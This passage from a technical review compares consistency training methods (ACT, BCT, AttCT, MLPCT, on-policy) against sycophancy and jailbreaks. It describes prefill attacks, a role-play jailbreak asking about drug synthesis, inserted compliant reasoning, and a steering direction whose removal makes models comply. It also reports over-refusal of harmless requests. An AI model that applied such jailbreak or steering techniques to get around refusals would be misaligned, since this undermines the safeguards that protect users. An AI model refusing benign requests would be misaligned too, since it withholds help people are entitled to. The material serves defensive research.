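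AttCT halved the ClearHarm compliance rate on the Gemma models but more than quadrupled it on Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before training. Qwen3 4B's rate also rose on the other two collections, from 2% to 22% and from 5% to 25%. Across the five models, AttCT narrowed the range of ClearHarm rates from 6–51% to 23–31%. It seems to have moved the models towards similar behaviour rather than simply strengthening refusal, which would have lowered every rate.

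The paper offers no usable jailbreak results for ACT. According to the table of results by model, ACT was not evaluated on jailbreaks, but a summary table lists average rates of 25%, 23% and 36% for it on the three collections. These are identical to BCT's averages in the same table, so the ACT row is probably a copying error.

### Hostile text in the model's own answer

Prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, provide no training signal for the activation methods. The prompt tokens come before the attacker's text and can't attend to it, so the losses and gradients for ACT, AttCT and MLPCT all start at zero.

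When an attacker writes the start of the model's reply, extending the activation losses into the reply isn't enough, because the attacker's words have no counterparts in the clean run. Gautam and colleagues' modified BCT loss avoids this problem by comparing next-token predictions instead of activations. The model can then learn to begin a refusal even after the attacker's text has started to comply.

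The jailbreak evaluation used 50 new attacks and measured the share of requests the model complied with under attack, minus the share it complied with when asked plainly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT, 46 after AttCT and 0 after BCT. On Gemma 3 27B, it was 36 points both before training and after AttCT, and 0 after BCT.

ACT raised the figure on Gemma to 80%, which a loss of zero can't explain. Something else in the training must have changed the model, but the paper doesn't identify it. The summary table lists 0% for MLPCT, but that result comes from training with MLPCT and BCT together.

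The result for BCT is strong, but a difference of zero means only that the attack did not increase the model's usual rate of compliance, so the model may still fulfil some harmful requests. The training data also included refusals, and Gautam and colleagues did not train a control on those refusals alone.

ACT failed here when models were trained on prefill attacks. Shah and colleagues trained their models on ordinary jailbreaks instead, and these models usually still refused when the researchers inserted compliant reasoning into their replies.

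Activation methods again have something to train on when the hostile text comes before the question. In Gautam and colleagues' persona test, 32 biographical facts made the untrained model adopt a harmful persona 93% of the time. Training on facts about Hitler reduced this to 0% with BCT and MLPCT, 49% with AttCT and 39% with ACT, averaged over 24 harmful personas. BCT's score probably overstates its advantage, because the four test questions were also in the pool of training questions and BCT had trained on the model's normal answers to them.

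### Transfer between jailbreak and sycophancy training

If sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks both come from a general sensitivity to added text, training against one should also reduce the other. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B with two training runs, one against each problem.

The BCT run on jailbreak pairs that reduced the held-out sycophancy ratio to 0.42 did not lower the ClearHarm rate, which was 49% before training and 51% after. Since the model became no better at resisting jailbreaks, the drop in sycophancy is hard to attribute to a general resistance to misleading text. Fine-tuning may instead have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions, as training on general instructions seems partly to have done.

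MLPCT on sycophancy pairs left the ClearHarm rate almost unchanged, at 47%. It did reduce the effect of prefill attacks from 52% to 34%, which is the only support for Gautam and colleagues' claim that this training improves performance on jailbreaks. BCT on jailbreaks also reduced the prefill figure to 34%, and BCT aimed at calming the model under repeated rejection reduced it to 40%. Because three quite different kinds of training had similar effects, much of the improvement may come from fine-tuning in general. The comparison doesn't include a control trained on ordinary instructions, which could show how much.

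The paper's main example of harmful transfer is unreliable. In one table, training for calmness raised the ClearHarm attack success rate from 49% to 87%. Another table lists the same two numbers as the rate at which the model refused harmful requests, which would mean the training made the model much safer. The paper's text draws opposite conclusions from the two tables.

Gautam and colleagues argue that transfer works when two problems need the same correction. Sycophancy and jailbreaks only partly meet this condition. In both cases the model should disregard the added text, but it should still answer a question that comes with a user's opinion and refuse a request that comes with a jailbreak.

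## Side effects on capability and on harmless requests

Consistency training can lower a model's accuracy, make it refuse harmless requests or change how it writes, and these effects can occur separately. ACT causes fewer such refusals than BCT but often lowers accuracy more, although researchers have described it as the gentler method.

### Accuracy after sycophancy training

After training models against sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues tested them on MMLU questions with no suggestion from the user. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

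| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | DPO | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 60.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 66.4 |

In their discussion, Irpan and colleagues credit ACT with smaller side effects on MMLU, but ACT scored below BCT on three of the five models. The margins of error are about one point either way, so many of the differences are too small to be meaningful. ACT's losses on Gemma 2 2B and Gemini and its gain on Gemma 3 27B are too large to dismiss as noise. On Gemini, ACT raised the share of wrong answers from 9.7% to 12.2%, about a quarter more mistakes, and hardly improved resistance to suggestions.

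The loss in accuracy depends partly on how much of the model ACT changes. When Irpan and colleagues trained only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, accuracy was 60.0% instead of 58.6%, but the model avoided the user's suggestion 60.0% of the time instead of 64.0%.

The source of BCT's target answers mattered far more than the choice between ACT and BCT. Gemini's score fell 24 points when it was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, but only about one point when it was trained on its own.

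Accuracy rose on several models, which is odd because neither method supplies correct answers. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant facts might help the model focus on relevant ones, or that ACT might prepare it for multiple-choice questions. The second explanation seems more likely, because DPO raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by 1.5 points, nearly as much as ACT did, but improved its resistance to suggestions much less. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 3 27B also gave far fewer unreadable answers after training on general instructions, so part of the gain may come from answering in the right format.

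Gautam and colleagues also measured MMLU accuracy after sycophancy training, and no method changed it by more than 1.6 points on any of their five models. This is weak evidence that BCT preserves accuracy, because their BCT runs barely changed how the models responded to suggestions. The ACT result is more informative because ACT removed nearly all of the suggestion's effect, and accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of its original value on every model.

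The separate check of general ability is hard to trust because two of the five models had the same average score before and after training. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three tests, which cover school arithmetic (GSM-8K), everyday inference (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.399 before training and after all four methods, whether the training targeted sycophancy or jailbreaks. Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.589 every time. Sixteen trained models are unlikely to match the originals to three decimals by chance, especially since the same methods changed these models' MMLU scores. The evaluation may have run the original weights without the trained LoRA matrices. Scores for the other three models did change, by at most 1.3 points.

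### Accuracy after training against attacks

Shah and colleagues found a larger cost for ACT when they trained reasoning models against jailbreaks. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 83.1 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.6 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

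Accuracy fell by an average of 5.0 points with ACT and 1.7 with BCT. Gemma 4, where the margins of error are about three points, is the only model for which chance could explain the whole difference. Shah and colleagues applied ACT as forcefully as each model could tolerate, which probably contributed to both the strong defence and the loss of accuracy. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, so some of the loss could come from overlong reasoning rather than worse answers. They don't report how often models ran out of tokens.

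Shah and colleagues report no scores without their extra loss term on harmless prompts. This term helped BCT in particular, so the table may overstate how well BCT performs in its usual form.

Performance losses varied much more between models after training against prompt injection. On classification tasks with no injection, ACT reduced GPT OSS's accuracy from 88.8% to 72.1% and Qwen3 1.7B's from 80.0% to 68.3%, while BCT reduced each by less than three points. But BCT reduced Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 69.6% to 6.7%, whereas ACT left it at 66.8%. Other BCT settings preserved Phi-4's performance but weakened its defence against adaptive attackers.

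BCT also seems to have lowered Gemini's MMLU score more in jailbreak training than in sycophancy training. Irpan and colleagues report a score of 85.4% for the jailbreak-trained model, almost five points below the untrained model's score in their sycophancy experiments. Gemma 3 4B's score was unchanged at 65.9%, and Gemma 3 27B's rose to 82.7%. They give no such scores for ACT because they ran this test only to compare new training answers with those from older models.

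### Refusing harmless requests

A model can retain its knowledge but still refuse harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues tested their jailbreak-trained models on XSTest and the harmless part of WildJailbreak, two collections of acceptable requests that look dangerous. The table gives the percentage of these requests that the models answered.

| Model | XSTest, before | ACT | BCT | WildJailbreak, before | ACT | BCT |
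|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.8 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.4 | 75.6 | 72.1 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 89.5 | 86.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.0 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

BCT lowered Gemini's WildJailbreak score by 25 points, which is far too much to be chance, even with 105 prompts. Most of the other differences are only a few prompts. XSTest had 86 prompts, so ACT and BCT differ by three answers there on Gemini. ACT's perfect WildJailbreak scores on the Gemma 3 models are only two or three answers better than before training. Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had virtually no effect on refusals of harmless requests. That fits the Gemma results, but on XSTest the ACT-trained Gemini refused about seven prompts that the original answered.

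The judge model adds further uncertainty. Irpan and colleagues labelled 104 responses to harmless requests themselves and agreed with the judge on 79% of them. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so agreement on the full test was probably higher, but the judge's errors could easily account for a gap of three answers.

BCT's high refusal rate on Gemini also depends on which run they chose to report. They again chose the run with the highest harmonic mean, this time of safety and helpfulness on two other sets of prompts. Suppose one run resists 97% of attacks and answers 75% of harmless requests, while another resists 80% and answers 88%. The harmonic means are 0.846 and 0.838, so they would report the first run, although the developer of a general assistant might prefer the second. Some other BCT runs reduced successful attacks less and preserved more helpfulness. There was no such choice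 with ACT on Gemini, because none of its runs reduced successful attacks by nearly as much as BCT's did.

Training with both losses at once didn't combine their advantages. Averaged over the two tests, Gemini answered 75.7% of harmless requests after the combined training, compared with 75.5% after BCT and 88.3% after ACT.

Irpan and colleagues left out the usual remedy for over-refusal, which is to add examples of the model answering harmless requests that look dangerous. They wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that such data would solve the problem, but they did not test this. The source of the training responses also affected how often models refused. Gemini answered 87.5% of the WildJailbreak requests after training on responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 73.1% after BCT. But on both Gemma 3 models, training on an older model's responses caused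 more refusals than BCT did.

### On-policy consistency training

Han and colleagues argue that BCT damages models because training on fixed target answers encourages them to memorise the wording. Their on-policy method avoids this by having a frozen copy of the original model score responses that the model writes during training.

Both methods aim for the same result. Let *P* be the original model's distribution of responses to the clean prompt and *Q* the trained model's distribution of responses to the wrapped prompt. With unlimited samples, the two losses would be:

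> BCT: KL(*P*, *Q*) + constant
>
> On-policy: KL(*Q*, *P*)

Each reaches its minimum when *Q* equals *P*. In practice, though, BCT often has only one stored answer per question. Suppose the original model would begin its answer to the atmosphere question with "The" 60% of the time and "Nitrogen" 40% of the time, and the stored answer begins with "The". A model that already ignores the user's opinion would still have a BCT loss of 0.51 on that token, so training would keep pushing "The" towards 100%. Under on-policy training, the model and the frozen copy would give the same probability to whichever word the model wrote. The difference would be zero, so training would not favour either wording.

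To reduce sycophancy, Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, GPT OSS 20B and Nvidia's Nemotron 30B on 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, then tested the models on 6,000 pairs based on new questions. The models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training.

The relative improvement is larger in BRR, which averaged 9.7 points before training, 5.5 after BCT and 2.4 after on-policy training. In one example, the prompt cited "a leading expert" for a wrong answer about the causes of lung cancer. The BCT-trained Qwen3 8B recalled the study that supported the right answer but still gave the expert's answer, while the model with on-policy training gave the right one.

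Han and colleagues may have undertrained BCT. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, at which BCT had no effect on Gemma 2 2B in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, and made about 220 updates, compared with about 890 for on-policy training. The two studies used different models and training set-ups, so this rate may have been high enough for Han and colleagues, but they do not report searching for the best one.

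BCT still lowered GPT OSS's scores by 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability: MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFEval (following precise instructions, such as a word limit). On-policy training kept the model within about seven points of its original scores. In their abstract, Han and colleagues cite a 28-point drop on MATH-500 as an example of the losses that on-policy training largely avoids. They don't name the model, but it is most likely GPT OSS after sycophancy training, since none of the MATH-500 losses they list for jailbreak training matches that figure.

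Jailbreak training had more severe effects. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Model and test | Before training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
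| GPT OSS 20B, MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B, GPQA-Diamond | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

On-policy training did better than BCT overall, but the paper's title overstates the result by claiming minimal capability degradation. Qwen3 8B lost over 21 points on MATH-500 and 19 on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3 4B kept its mathematics and science scores but lost 16 points on IFEval, compared with 39 under BCT. Learning to disregard the instructions in jailbreaks may also have made the model less likely to follow legitimate ones.

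On-policy training can cause over-refusal too. Han and colleagues also used it to make models mention safety facts, for example that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B's score on harmless questions about similar topics fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The other two models' scores did not fall.

The method is also much slower than BCT. Three on-policy sycophancy runs took about 48 hours, while six BCT runs took about 2.5 hours, including the time to generate the answers.

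### Why BCT damages some models

Output supervision alone does not explain BCT's performance losses. On-policy training also supervises the output, yet it lowered GPT OSS's MATH-500 score by only about two points. ACT does not supervise the output, but it reduced MMLU accuracy more than BCT did in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

Fixed answers can't be the whole explanation either. Irpan and colleagues trained the Gemma models on them with no clear loss of accuracy. In Han and colleagues' safety-fact experiment, training Qwen3 4B on fixed answers left its general scores unchanged within the margin of error.

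A likelier cause is forceful training on a narrow set of answers. Han and colleagues describe jailbreak training data that contains only harmful requests, so a model could satisfy the BCT loss by refusing everything. They report heavy over-refusal on GPT OSS after BCT. Shah and colleagues trained the same model with the same learning rate and about as many harmful pairs, but added harmless prompts, and its MMLU score fell by only 2.4 points. The two studies used different tests and somewhat different settings, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

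The on-policy training data had the same gap, but Han and colleagues trained GPT OSS much more gently with that method, using a tenth of BCT's learning rate and about 16 updates instead of about 110. Gentler training might have prevented the damage to the BCT model too. On Qwen3 8B, on-policy training again used a tenth of BCT's learning rate but made twice as many updates, and the two methods lowered MATH-500 scores by almost the same amount.

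Training on fixed answers probably makes the problem worse, since it keeps changing a model that already ignores the cue. To measure how much worse, researchers would have to train both versions with the same harmless data and compare them at equal resistance to attacks, but nobody has published such a comparison.

### How the models refuse

Irpan and colleagues selected examples from Gemini that show BCT's flat refusals and ACT's more talkative ones. One jailbreak asks the model to play a boastful expert who never declines a question, then asks how to extract an ingredient of MDMA. After BCT, Gemini dropped the role, declined and offered to discuss general chemistry. After ACT, it kept the boastful voice but gave only warnings about poisoning and prison.

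When another jailbreak asked for a synthetic opioid recipe, both versions of Gemini declined, but the ACT-trained one also explained the dangers of making the drug and gave an addiction helpline number. The two BCT refusals open with almost the same sentence about being programmed to be a safe assistant. This fits Irpan and colleagues' suggestion that BCT makes responses less varied, although they did not measure variety or report how often each style occurred.

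The training targets may explain the difference. BCT's target is an answer to the bare request, which contains no character to play, whereas ACT lets the model draw on the role-play while it writes. An explanation or a helpline number may help a user more than a flat refusal, but a model that stays in character also has more chances to reveal something harmful.

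## Whether the two methods teach the same change

ACT-trained and BCT-trained models tend to refuse in different styles, which is weak evidence that the two methods change a model's internals differently. The training losses, the models' activations and experiments that interfere with the trained models as they run provide better evidence about whether they do.

### How the two losses can come apart

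Training can lower one method's loss without lowering the other's. Suppose a model's last-layer vector has two entries, and its score for (B) minus its score for (A) is ten times the second entry. The first entry has no effect on the answer. On the clean prompt the vector is (3.0, 0.1), so (B) scores one point higher than (A). On the wrapped prompt it is (8.0, −0.1), so (A) scores one point higher than (B).

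| | Vector | Squared distance from clean | Probability of (B) | BCT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | (3.0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Wrapped prompt, before training | (8.0, −0.1) | 25.04 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Wrapped prompt, possible result of ACT | (4.0, −0.1) | 1.04 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Wrapped prompt, possible result of BCT | (9.0, 0.1) | 36.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The user's opinion changes the first entry by 5.0 and the second by 0.2. Only the second change affects the answer, switching it from (B) to (A), but the first accounts for nearly all of the squared distance. ACT could therefore remove 96% of the distance by eliminating the first change and still leave the answer wrong. BCT could correct the answer while the distance grew, because its loss does not depend on the first entry.

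The two methods are less separate than the example suggests. If ACT's loss reached zero, the answer would be right too. In a real network, a difference that doesn't affect the next token can still affect later ones.

### Tracking the losses during training

Irpan and colleagues asked whether ACT was equivalent to BCT. While training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, they recorded ACT's loss (the activation distance) during BCT and BCT's loss (the cross-entropy) during ACT. If the two losses led to similar weight changes, training on either one should lower both. Instead, BCT increased the activation distance, and ACT barely lowered the cross-entropy. Yet the two methods reduced this model's sycophancy about equally.

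This is good evidence that the methods adjust the weights differently, but weaker evidence that they remove the cue's influence in different ways, because each curve also reflects changes unrelated to the cue. ACT's target comes from the original model, so any fine-tuning that changes how the model processes ordinary questions can increase the activation distance. A control run on text without cues would show how much of BCT's increase came from such changes.

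The cross-entropy covers the whole response, and the chosen option may be only a small part of it. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and ACT lowers the loss on the answer letter from 1.31 to 0.31. The average loss per token then falls by only 0.01. The loss on the other 99 tokens mostly measures whether the model reproduces the wording of the stored response, which ACT does not train it to do. The curve can therefore stay nearly flat even when the answers change a lot.

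Gautam and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model with all four of their methods and two random seeds. At every training step, they computed all four losses from the same run of the model. Training with ACT, AttCT or MLPCT also lowered the losses of the other two. BCT mainly lowered its own loss, and the activation-level methods lowered that loss by less than BCT did. The four losses have different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

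The agreement among the activation-level methods partly follows from the model's architecture. A model computes its attention weights and MLP states from the residual stream, so if ACT makes the stream match the clean run, the attention weights and MLP states will usually move closer to it as well. The MLP blocks also write back into the stream, so matching the MLP states tends to bring the stream closer too. The agreement supports grouping the three methods together, but it would probably appear whatever change in the attention heads produced the match.

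BCT's curves in this experiment are harder to interpret, because BCT hardly worked on Gemma 3 4B in the same paper. Irpan and colleagues' curves are better evidence about BCT, since their BCT run did reduce sycophancy.

### Comparing the directions of change

Gautam and colleagues also measured how each method shifts the model's activations. They ran the original and trained versions of Gemma 3 4B on 300 MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion and recorded vectors at the last prompt token. For each method *m*, they took the average difference on identical prompts:

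> Δ(*m*) = average over prompts of [ *h*(trained with *m*) − *h*(original) ]

They calculated this separately for the vectors that the attention and MLP blocks produce, then compared the methods using cosine similarity. A cosine of 1 means two methods shift the activations in the same direction, 0 means the directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Comparison | Place in the network | Cosine |
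|---|---|---|
| ACT, AttCT and MLPCT with one another | Attention output, layer 13 | About 0.75 |
| ACT, AttCT and MLPCT with one another | MLP output, layer 13 | About 0.79 |
| BCT with those three | Both outputs, layer 13 | Near 0 |
| BCT with those three | MLP output, layer 28 | −0.22 to −0.45 |

The vectors have 2,560 entries. Two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so chance can't explain either the agreement at layer 13 or the negative values at layer 28.

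Gautam and colleagues ran two controls to test other explanations. To see whether any fine-tuning would shift activations in a similar direction, they trained a LoRA on general instructions without a consistency loss. The direction of its activation shift was far from those of the activation-level methods at every layer. They also used random vectors, scaled to the average length of the real shifts, to check whether any disturbance of that size would produce the same pattern. The cosines for these vectors were near zero.

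In a further test, they added each method's direction to the original model at one place and measured the resulting shift at a later one, for 19 such pairs of places. The direction from one activation-level method largely reproduced the later shifts of the other two. BCT's direction reproduced those shifts much less well, though better than a random vector, and the direction from general instructions did no better than a random vector. BCT therefore seems to have a little in common with the activation-level methods.

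The agreement among ACT, AttCT and MLPCT shows that they move the activations to a similar place, but not how they do it. If each method moved the activations on the wrapped prompt all the way to their clean values, every shift would equal the clean vector minus the original wrapped vector. The cosine between any two shifts would then be exactly 1, even if the methods had changed different attention heads.

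Gautam and colleagues also argue that the three methods share a linear pathway. They used 32 prompts and the three methods to fit a linear rule that predicts the shift in the MLP output at layer 13 from the shift in the attention output. The rule fitted well, whereas a similar rule for general instruction training explained only 20% of the variation. But a rule fitted to BCT's shifts also did well overall, though less consistently across the vector's entries. A linear relationship therefore does not distinguish BCT from the other methods.

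The evidence that BCT makes a distinct correction is weak because it comes from a model that BCT had barely corrected. The choice of prompts weakens it further. The cosines are averages over prompts where the original model failed and at least one trained model succeeded, and most of those successes presumably came from the activation-level methods.

Gautam and colleagues added BCT's direction and the average activation-level direction to the original model and measured the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the suggested one. At several places in the network, the largest effects of the two directions had opposite signs. If the activation-level direction favours the correct answer there, BCT's favours the suggested one. Gautam and colleagues interpret this as a sign that BCT learns a different correction, but BCT's direction may not be a correction at all.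 Repeating the comparison with a higher BCT learning rate would help to decide between these interpretations.

Even if both methods worked, a cosine near zero would not prove that they worked differently in every important respect, because later layers can turn quite different internal changes into the same output. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of finding a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. On one task, directions from a probe (a simple predictor trained on activations) had an average absolute cosine of 0.01 to 0.03 with those learned by LoRA. Yet the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks.

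The methods may also have more in common than these directions suggest, since Gupta and colleagues found that most errors that remain after training with BCT, ACT, AttCT or RMCT still depend on the same few attention heads.

### Blocking the change in the residual stream

To learn how the shifts reach the answer, Gautam and colleagues next ran the original model three times on each of 32 prompts. They left the first run unaltered. In the second, they added a method's direction to an attention or MLP output and recorded how this changed the residual stream in later layers. In the third, they added the direction again but subtracted the recorded change from the residual stream at one later layer.

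Suppose that adding ACT's direction raises the margin by 3.0, and that 0.1 of this remains after the subtraction. The share that passed through the stream at that layer is:

> (3.0 − 0.1) / 3.0 = 0.97

For all four methods, including BCT, subtracting the change at any of the middle layers tested removed essentially all of the effect. Gautam and colleagues conclude that BCT acts through the same residual stream as the other methods but along a different direction.

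The result follows almost entirely from how a transformer works, because each layer passes information to the next only through the residual stream. If the researchers add a vector at the last prompt token and later subtract everything it changed in the stream, the remaining layers receive the original activations and compute the original answer. A random vector would give the same result. The test is a useful check on the experiment, but it can't show that BCT and ACT use the same attention heads or remove the cue's effect at the same point.

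Gautam and colleagues also copied single activations from the trained models into the original model, using questions on which the original gave the suggested answer and activation-level training had corrected it. Copying ACT's residual stream at layer 26 restored the right answer 78% of the time, so by that layer the stream contained most of what the model needed to answer correctly. Copying from the BCT model helped only slightly, but BCT was also at a disadvantage in this test because the questions were ones that the other methods had fixed.

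### Replacing the model's reasoning

Shah and colleagues found a clearer difference between working versions of ACT and BCT. They took jailbreaks that had succeeded against each original reasoning model and saved the reasoning that led it to comply. They then gave the same jailbreaks to the trained models, with the saved reasoning inserted in place of the models' own. The trained models wrote only the final answer.

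After ACT, all five models refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of them complied after BCT. In one example, a request for drug-making instructions was presented as a chemistry lesson, and the inserted reasoning contained a plan for a step-by-step walkthrough. The ACT-trained Qwen3 8B refused in its first sentence, while the BCT-trained version began to list starting materials.

This fits Shah and colleagues' hypothesis that BCT ties a refusal to the reasoning before it. BCT gives the model no examples of refusing after it has reasoned toward compliance. With ACT, the inserted reasoning comes after the trained chat-format tokens, so it can't change their activations. The model can still attend to those tokens when it writes the answer.

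Two harder versions of the test on Qwen3 8B support the result for ACT. In one, Shah and colleagues left the inserted reasoning unfinished so the model could add to it. The model continued the compliant reasoning for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, but refused 95% of the time. In the other, they inserted the complete reasoning and the first sentence of a compliant answer. The model still refused all 82 requests.

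The test shows that ACT's defence doesn't depend on the model writing safe reasoning first, but it doesn't prove that the six trained positions alone cause the refusal. ACT changes attention weights that the model uses at every position, so it could also change how the model responds to the inserted reasoning. Researchers could separate these possibilities by using the ACT weights up to the start of the reasoning and the original weights from then on.

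The comparison with BCT also has limits. Shah and colleagues counted refusals with a heuristic, which may misjudge an answer that starts cautiously and then complies. BCT was also a weak defence on Qwen3 1.7B even with the model's original reasoning, so some of that model's failures would have happened without the replacement. A control with harmless requests and their usual reasoning would show whether the ACT-trained models refuse whenever someone inserts reasoning from another model.

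The result may not apply to BCT in general. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini with its thinking mode off, the targets contained no separate reasoning for a refusal to depend on. The result also provides little evidence about sycophancy tests in which the model answers with a single letter.

### A direction that controls refusal

Earlier research on models that answer directly had found that a single direction in activation space can control refusal. Shah and colleagues tested whether ACT produces a similar direction in reasoning models. At each layer *l*, they averaged the difference between the ACT-trained and original models on the training jailbreaks, over the shared chat-format tokens:

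> *d*(*l*) = average of [ *h*(*l*; ACT) − *h*(*l*; original) ], scaled to length 1

They then added α × *d* to the original model's activations in later layers while it responded to new jailbreaks, and subtracted α × *d* from the ACT-trained model's activations in the same way. If the direction controls refusal, the original model should start to refuse and the ACT-trained model should start to comply. They also added the direction while the original model answered harmless requests, to see whether the model would refuse them. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen3 8B in per cent.

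| Strength α | Original model plus direction, jailbreaks | ACT model minus direction, jailbreaks | Original model plus direction, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 94.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 20.7 |

At a strength of 10, the two models almost swapped behaviour. Shah and colleagues read a sample of the ACT model's responses and confirmed that they contained real harmful content, usually with a thin disclaimer about fiction. At a strength of 5, the direction made the original model refuse most jailbreaks but no harmless requests.

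The effect was less clear on the other models. On Qwen3 1.7B, adding the direction at a strength of 20 raised the original model's refusals of jailbreaks to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the ACT model's to zero, but the original model also refused 56.1% of harmless requests. On Phi-4-reasoning, each model partly took on the other's behaviour, though many responses were empty. On Gemma 4, adding the direction raised the original model's refusals from 7% to 34%, but the ACT model still refused 98.0% of jailbreaks after it was subtracted. On GPT OSS, adding the direction at a strength of 400 produced refusals about half the time, and the other two conditions produced unusable text.

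On the Qwen models, changing activations along this direction is enough to turn refusal on or off. But ACT may also change other directions. Averaging removes any changes that differ from prompt to prompt, and a large enough change along this direction may override parts of the defence that lie elsewhere.

The experiment also can't show that ACT and BCT differ, because Shah and colleagues did not extract or test a direction from BCT. If the original model already has a direction that controls refusal, BCT might move activations along it as well, perhaps at different tokens. Extracting a BCT direction before the reasoning and at the start of the final answer would test this. It would also show whether the decision comes later with BCT, as the experiment with replaced reasoning suggests.

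### Combining the methods

When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini with both ACT and BCT, jailbreaks succeeded about as often as after BCT alone (6.6% against 5.7%, with overlapping 95% intervals). If the two methods made different useful changes, training with both might have worked better than either alone.

ACT alone reduced Gemini's average attack success rate by about a third. If it had also stopped a third of the attacks that got past BCT, the rate with both methods would have been roughly 3.8%. The observed rate is clearly higher, so ACT did not add its usual protection in this run.

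That could mean that ACT stops only attacks that BCT already stops, or that the ACT loss had almost no influence. Irpan and colleagues suspect the second, because they kept the very small loss weight that had worked best for ACT alone. Tracking the activation distance during combined training would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the distance rose as it did during BCT alone on Gemma, then the ACT loss was probably too weak to matter, and the run would be weak evidence about whether the methods are complementary.

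Gautam and colleagues suggest that BCT's distinct direction makes it complementary to the activation-level methods, and they describe their combined runs as a negative result. But none of those runs included BCT. The runs combined the methods that their analysis had found to be most alike, pairing ACT with AttCT on Gemma 3 4B, AttCT with MLPCT on Llama 3.1 8B, and ACT with MLPCT on Qwen3 4B.

The main test also left little room for improvement, because ACT alone had already brought the BRR on Gemma 3 4B almost to zero. The three combinations ended between 0.004 and 0.010. On the opinion questions, which left much more room, eight of the nine combined runs were more sycophantic than either of their component methods alone. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that combining activation-level methods works better than using one alone.

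Gautam and colleagues tested BCT combined with MLPCT, an activation-level method, only against prefill attacks. BCT alone had already reached 0% on those attacks, so the test could not have shown a benefit from adding MLPCT.

Shah and colleagues leave open the question of combining the two methods in reasoning models. They suggest that ACT could set the model's state before it reasons, while an output-level method trains the reasoning and answer that follow. A fair test would need a task where both methods leave errors, and loss weights that let both losses fall. It should also compare which prompts each method fails on, since combining methods that fail on the same prompts would add little. Gupta and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B give some reason to expect different failures. BCT was much better than ACT against a planted earlier answer, and ACT was better against an argument for a wrong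 option.

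## Where in the network sensitivity to cues lives

ACT matches the residual stream, MLPCT the MLP states and AttCT the attention patterns, and each of them reduces sycophancy. These reductions don't show that the fault was in the part each method trained, because "where sensitivity to cues lives" can mean at least four things, and the answer depends on which is meant.

| Question | How to answer it |
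|---|---|
| Where does the cue's influence travel? | Run the model on the wrapped prompt, reset chosen components to their clean values and count how many answers recover |
| Where can the influence be read off? | Predict the answer from the activations at some layer, or copy those activations into another model |
| Which weights does a fix change? | Copy the trained weights into the original model, a few layers at a time |
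| Where does the training loss apply? | The trainer decides this, so there is nothing to measure |

### Why a successful loss does not locate the fault

Suppose a network has two layers. The first copies the user's opinion, which has strength *c*, into the question with weight *a*, and the second copies it from the question to the answer with weight *b*. The opinion then raises the suggested option's score by *abc*. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the score rises by 1.

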